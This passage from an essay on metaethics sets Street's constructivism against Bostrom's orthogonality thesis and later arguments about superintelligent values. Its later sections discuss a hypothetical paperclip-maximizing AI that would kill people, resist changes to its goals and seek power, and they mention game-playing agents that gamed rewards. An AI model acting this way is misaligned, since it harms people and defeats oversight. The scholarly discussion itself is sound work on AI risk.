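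Street's rule, as in the case of Beth and the chili, is that deeper values prevail. Greif describes a conflict that the rule does not obviously resolve. A woman conceals that she is a lesbian. Her sexuality matters more to her than any other single thing, but her religion, her fear of rejection and several other concerns count against living openly. Neither the rule nor the concept of valuing settles whether the weaker values can together outweigh the strongest one.

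Street replies that people also have views about trade-offs, which they can test against their other values. For example, a smoker who prefers pleasure now to health later may be giving his future health too little weight by his own standards if he has projects he badly wants to complete in his seventies. If someone has no view about a trade-off and her other values do not imply one, a Humean can say that there is no fact about what she has most reason to do. That is easy to accept when the choice is what to have for lunch, but harder when it is whether to live openly or risk drowning.

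Greif thinks this leaves people little room to be wrong about their values. Suppose the smoker understands all this, says "To hell with it!" and carries on smoking. He may be underrating his health, or he may have stopped valuing it so much, in which case he is making no mistake. Greif sees no way for Street to tell which is true. But there is often other evidence. If the smoker still plans for his seventies and regrets every packet, he probably values his health as much as before.

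Greif is right that a complete change of values would leave nothing to be mistaken about, and this limits what Street can say to the rescuer. Street can tell her that contingency gives her no reason to care less about strangers. But if thinking about contingency destroys her concern anyway, and nothing else she values supports it, Street can't claim that she still has a reason to save the child.

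The same limit applies to people's judgments about their own pasts. Greif imagines a former member of the Ku Klux Klan who deeply regrets what he did. If he knew all the relevant facts at the time and was a racist at heart, then on Street's view he had no conclusive reason to leave the Klan. Greif argues that his regret therefore cannot be correct. But the distinction between moral reasons and reasons overall leaves room for some regret. The man can regret doing something terrible to people he now cares about without believing that his values at the time gave him reason to stop, though he cannot say that he should have known better.

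Greif concludes that Humean constructivism is a kind of relativism. This seems correct, and Street later planned a book titled *How to Be a Relativist about Normativity*. In her version, the standards that determine a person's reasons come from that person, not from whoever is speaking. So if two historians make conflicting claims about what Caligula had reason to do, they really disagree, and at least one of them is wrong.

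Maclure answers the charge of relativism by explaining how people can still justify their moral judgments to one another. They can test each judgment against others they are confident about, both general and particular. For example, someone who is unsure about assisted dying can compare it with a patient's right to refuse life-saving treatment and with the practice of sedating dying patients until death. This method works well between people who share many values, but we may share no value with the ideally coherent Caligula that we could start from.

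## Would a superintelligence have to share our values?

The ideally coherent Caligula exists only in thought experiments, but some researchers worry that people could build something like him, a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than any human) with goals that are terrible for us. Street's view applies to every possible agent, so it bears on whether an intelligent machine would have to share our values, even though her essay is not about machines.

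The philosopher Nick Bostrom thinks a superintelligence would not have to share our values. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) defends the orthogonality thesis, that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and by "intelligence" Bostrom roughly means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to ends. A machine could use this skill to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to make as many paperclips as possible. Bostrom thinks we underestimate how much minds can differ because we know only human ones. Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem very different to us, but their minds are very similar compared with the full range of possible minds. Even an intelligent alien would probably care about food, injury or offspring, because it evolved,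 but a machine need not care about any of these.

Bostrom allows some exceptions. For example, a very simple system might not have room for complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

### Motivation and reasons

Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is about what an intelligent agent could be motivated to pursue. It is easy to confuse with Street's Humean constructivism, which is a view about reasons. Street denies that being an agent commits anyone to moral values. Neither claim settles what the machines people build will value, which is an empirical question. Bostrom notes that a combination of goal and intelligence can be logically possible but hard to engineer.

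A realist can accept Bostrom's orthogonality thesis and reject Street's view by holding that some intelligent agents ignore the reasons they have. Bostrom says his thesis does not presuppose Hume's theory that beliefs cannot move anyone to act without some desire, though that theory would explain how a machine could know everything about morality and not care. Even if some beliefs can motivate on their own, a machine might have desires strong enough to override them, or it might become extremely intelligent without ever acquiring those beliefs. It might also be so alien that nothing in it corresponds to our beliefs and desires. Bostrom takes no side on whether Parfit's man with Future Tuesday Indifference is irrational, because the man could be an excellent planner either way.

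Street's view does not entail Bostrom's orthogonality thesis either. Suppose high intelligence could develop only in creatures who grew up among others, and growing up this way always made them value company. Every highly intelligent agent would then value company, even though, on Street's view, an agent who didn't would not be making a mistake. Street's insects and the coherent Caligula lend Bostrom's thesis some support, since they seem to be possible agents who are intelligent and have very strange values. But Street needs only some coherent agents without moral values to be possible, which is a weaker claim than Bostrom's that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible.

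### A machine that values only paperclips

Suppose a superintelligent machine values only paperclips. Its factual beliefs are correct, its plans are consistent, and it could make more paperclips by using the atoms in our bodies.

According to the realist, the machine has a reason to spare us no matter what it values. It might still fail to act on this reason, either because it never notices the reason or because it notices and does not care.

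A Kantian would say that the machine has a reason to spare us because it is an agent. If Korsgaard is right, it must value its own humanity, by which she means its capacity to act on reasons. If her further argument that reasons are public also works, it must value ours too. On this view, an agent that values only paperclips cannot be fully coherent, so the machine as described is impossible. A machine that recognised and corrected its incoherence would spare us. But Korsgaard's argument does not guarantee that a machine would correct it, and a machine with incoherent values might still plan superbly.

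On Street's view, the machine has most reason to turn us into paperclips if that would produce the most paperclips. Because it is coherent, it would also be motivated to do so. It has reason to spare us only while we are useful to it or able to retaliate. Street and the realist therefore disagree about whether the machine is making a mistake, but they could predict the same behavior.

This verdict follows from Street's account only if the machine really values paperclips, in her sense of the word. A system that merely steers the world towards more paperclips, much as a thermostat steers a room towards a temperature, has no practical standpoint and so no reasons, though it could be just as dangerous.

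Bostrom also argues that agents with very different final goals would tend to pursue some of the same means. An agent is more likely to achieve a goal if it continues to exist and keeps that goal, so the paperclip machine has reason to protect itself and to stop us from changing its values. De Maagt's universal means are similar. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) concludes from this kind of argument that if agents with most possible goals would tend to seek power, developers should not be extremely confident, before they release a very capable agent, that it won't seek power.

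### Would it discover that paperclips don't matter?

Many people find it hard to believe that a mind much more intelligent than ours would go on making paperclips. To take over the world, it would have to master mathematics, engineering and human psychology. If there are also truths about what is worth doing, we can reasonably ask why the machine would miss them when humans, who are much less intelligent, have worked out that suffering matters far more than paperclips.

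Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon make an argument of this kind. They point out that a superintelligence, by definition, greatly outperforms humans in virtually every domain, including ethics. So, they argue, a machine clever enough to escape our control should also be able to reflect on its goals. Häggström (2021) replies to them in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*.

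Häggström agrees that a paperclip-maximizing machine could reflect on its goal, but says it would need a criterion for comparing goals. Suppose the machine considers preserving ecosystems instead. It still cares only about paperclips, so it would judge both goals by how many paperclips they would lead to, and its existing goal would almost always lead to more. Häggström describes an exception in which a more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the new goal, and offers to maintain a heap of 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

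This reply fits well with Street's claim that we can test our values only against other values. But Häggström admits that the reply is somewhat circular, because it assumes that a machine can have a final goal that reasoning would not change, which his opponents deny. The reply also works best for a machine with a single goal. An agent with many values can use some of them to criticise others and may change a great deal, though on Street's view the result still depends on the values it started with.

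Häggström thinks moral truth would make every superintelligence good only if objective moral truths exist, any sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and learning them compels the agent to act accordingly. He calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order".

Dung argues in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* that even moral realism and internalism together would not guarantee a moral superintelligence. In the strong form he considers, internalism is the view that anyone who sincerely judges that she ought to do something is motivated to do it. Both positions have considerable support among specialists in metaethics, with about 65% accepting or leaning towards moral realism and about 41% towards internalism in a 2020 survey that Dung cites.

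Dung argues that internalism is only a claim about what counts as a moral judgment. A professor might write excellent ethics papers and give good moral advice, yet be completely unmoved by any of it. Internalists say that she isn't making a genuine moral judgment when she calls something wrong, but they don't usually deny that she could exist. Dung finds it "not comforting" that they could say the same of a machine that declares killing wrong and then turns everyone into paperclips.

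This defeats the attempt to derive a machine's safety from the definition of a moral judgment. But a realist could instead claim that really understanding why suffering is bad tends to cause a change in what an agent wants, as it sometimes does with people. Dung suggests in reply that a machine's final goal may be like our drives to eat and breathe, which we don't revise. This is not very convincing, because hunger strikers at least overrule their drive to eat. His better reply is that in reinforcement learning, where a system learns to get as much of some reward as possible, the designers choose the reward and can train a capable system on a very silly one. Some systems that play video games, for example, have learned to move in circles indefinitely because this earned points. Dung leaves open whether designers could train the much broader abilities of a superintelligence with just any reward.

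Even if all superintelligences came to share the same values, we might not like those values. *What might superintelligences value?*, a 2015 Oxford University Press blog post, suggests that every rational agent wants knowledge, and that superintelligences trying to understand the universe might discover a cosmic purpose that transforms their desires. But humans might be irrelevant to this purpose, and a machine designed to be friendly might reluctantly set us aside. Häggström mentions a similar possibility from Bostrom's later work. If pleasure is all that matters, a perfectly moral machine might replace us with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

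### Starting from similar values

If Street is right, there are no moral values that every agent would reach by reasoning well from its own starting point. According to Guardo, she has claimed that every standpoint does lead to one conclusion, constructivism itself. But a paperclip machine that accepted constructivism would learn only that its reasons depend on its valuing paperclips. Guardo doubts even this convergence, because Street's argument relies on standards of evidence that a sufficiently strange thinker might not share.

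Street explains agreement among human beings by their similar starting values and similar circumstances. Humean constructivism leaves open whether particular machines will come to share our values in either of these ways. Bostrom gives an example of each. A machine that copies a person's brain in detail might inherit that person's motivations. An agent that needs others to trust it might have reason to make honouring its commitments a final goal, and to let them check that it has this goal.

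Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, thinks that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, already get their values from us. He argues that the orthogonality thesis does not apply to them, because knowledge and values evolved together. An animal's values direct its attention to food and danger from the start, rather than being added later to a neutral picture of the world. Without them, it would have far too many possibilities to consider. Even in chess, with about 30 possible moves at each of 60 turns, there are some 4 × 10<sup>88</sup> sequences to examine. Language models avoid this problem by learning from human texts what is relevant, and they absorb the writers' values at the same time. Heylighen says that if someone asked such a model to design a system for maximising paperclip production, it would never suggest using human flesh. He thinks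 that forcing a system to pursue paperclips alone would again leave it with too many possibilities to consider, making it less intelligent.

Heylighen is probably right that an intelligent agent needs some way to tell what is relevant, but that does not mean it needs *human* values. The best chess programs do not examine every sequence of moves either. They have learned which positions are promising, and they play far better than any person, with winning as their only objective. A paperclip machine could likewise learn what is relevant to making paperclips. Heylighen's argument is more persuasive about how language models acquire their first values. But as Dung points out, developers also train commercial models by reinforcement learning, and this could change what the models pursue.

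*When LLMs Modify Themselves* (Stroganov, 2026) provides some evidence about the values that language models express. In the study, six models repeatedly rewrote their own system prompts, the standing instructions that a model reads before a conversation. Each model started with an empty prompt, tested its drafts in conversations, and could stop whenever it saw no point in further changes. Across 54 runs, honesty, clarity and curiosity recurred in the prompts of all six models, and they persisted even in a run with about a hundred revisions. The models differed in their other values and in when they stopped. Two Claude models declared themselves finished in every run, while GPT-4o did so in only 11% of its runs.

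This is weak evidence that reflection leads different minds to the same values, because companies had already trained all six models to be assistants, so the models did not start from very different places. Stroganov also measured what the models wrote in their prompts, not how they behaved, and a model that writes "be honest" may not be honest itself.

*Do LLMs Have Values?* (2026) reports that the values of GPT, Qwen and Llama models became more concentrated from one generation to the next. The extra training that turns a raw model into an assistant also shifted its values, in directions that varied between models. These results suggest that a machine's values depend heavily on how people make it. They don't show whether it would be rational for the machine to have other values, so a realist or a Kantian can accept them too.

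### Which values to give a machine

Developers who can influence a machine's values have to decide which ones to aim for. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, discuss how realism and constructivism affect this decision. The options include what people want, what they would want if fully informed, the result of a vote, and whatever the true moral theory recommends.

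If realism is true, Street's evolutionary argument suggests that our values may be badly wrong, and a powerful machine that acted on them could cause a moral catastrophe. We could instead tell the machine to follow the true theory, whatever it is, but Dale and Saad reply that we would still be relying on our own suspect judgment in choosing that instruction.

If moral facts depend on our attitudes, as constructivists hold, evolution cannot have led us away from them in the same way, just as it cannot have made us wrong about all the rules of etiquette. But Dale and Saad doubt that constructivism removes the problem. Evolution may have distorted our judgment about constructivism too, and some particular values may fail the constructivist's own test. Suppose someone believes that wasting food is always wrong, but would give up this belief if she knew how evolution had produced it. She is then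 mistaken by her own standards, which is a reason not to build her belief into a machine. Dale and Saad add that even if realism made the problem unsolvable, that would not show that realism is false.

Dale and Saad mostly discuss a simple version of constructivism, in which moral facts result from applying a procedure to the attitudes of actual people. Street's version raises a further difficulty, because it implies that people with different values may have reason to want different machines, with no independent fact about which of them is right. Telling a machine to do whatever there is most reason to do would not help unless the developers also specified whose reasons they meant. Otherwise, a machine that already valued only paperclips could follow the instruction by making paperclips.

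Dale and Saad also worry that a machine with human values might abandon them on learning that evolution produced them. Street's answer to the rescuer on the riverbank suggests that it need not, because the contingency of a value is not in itself a reason to give it up. But by the same reasoning, a paperclip machine could keep its goal after learning that it began as a programmer's joke.

As a safeguard, Dale and Saad suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different moral and metaethical views, which could act only if most or all of its members agreed. They hope that an argument that misled some members would fail to persuade others, so the parliament would do nothing and people could correct the mistake later. In one proposed test, the members see fabricated evidence that people believe premature death is bad only because of evolution, then vote on whether to kill someone in return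 for a slightly larger budget. One member is a constructivist. If it were a Humean that valued human life, the evidence would give it no reason to vote for the killing. If it valued only the budget, it would have reason to vote for the killing even without the evidence.
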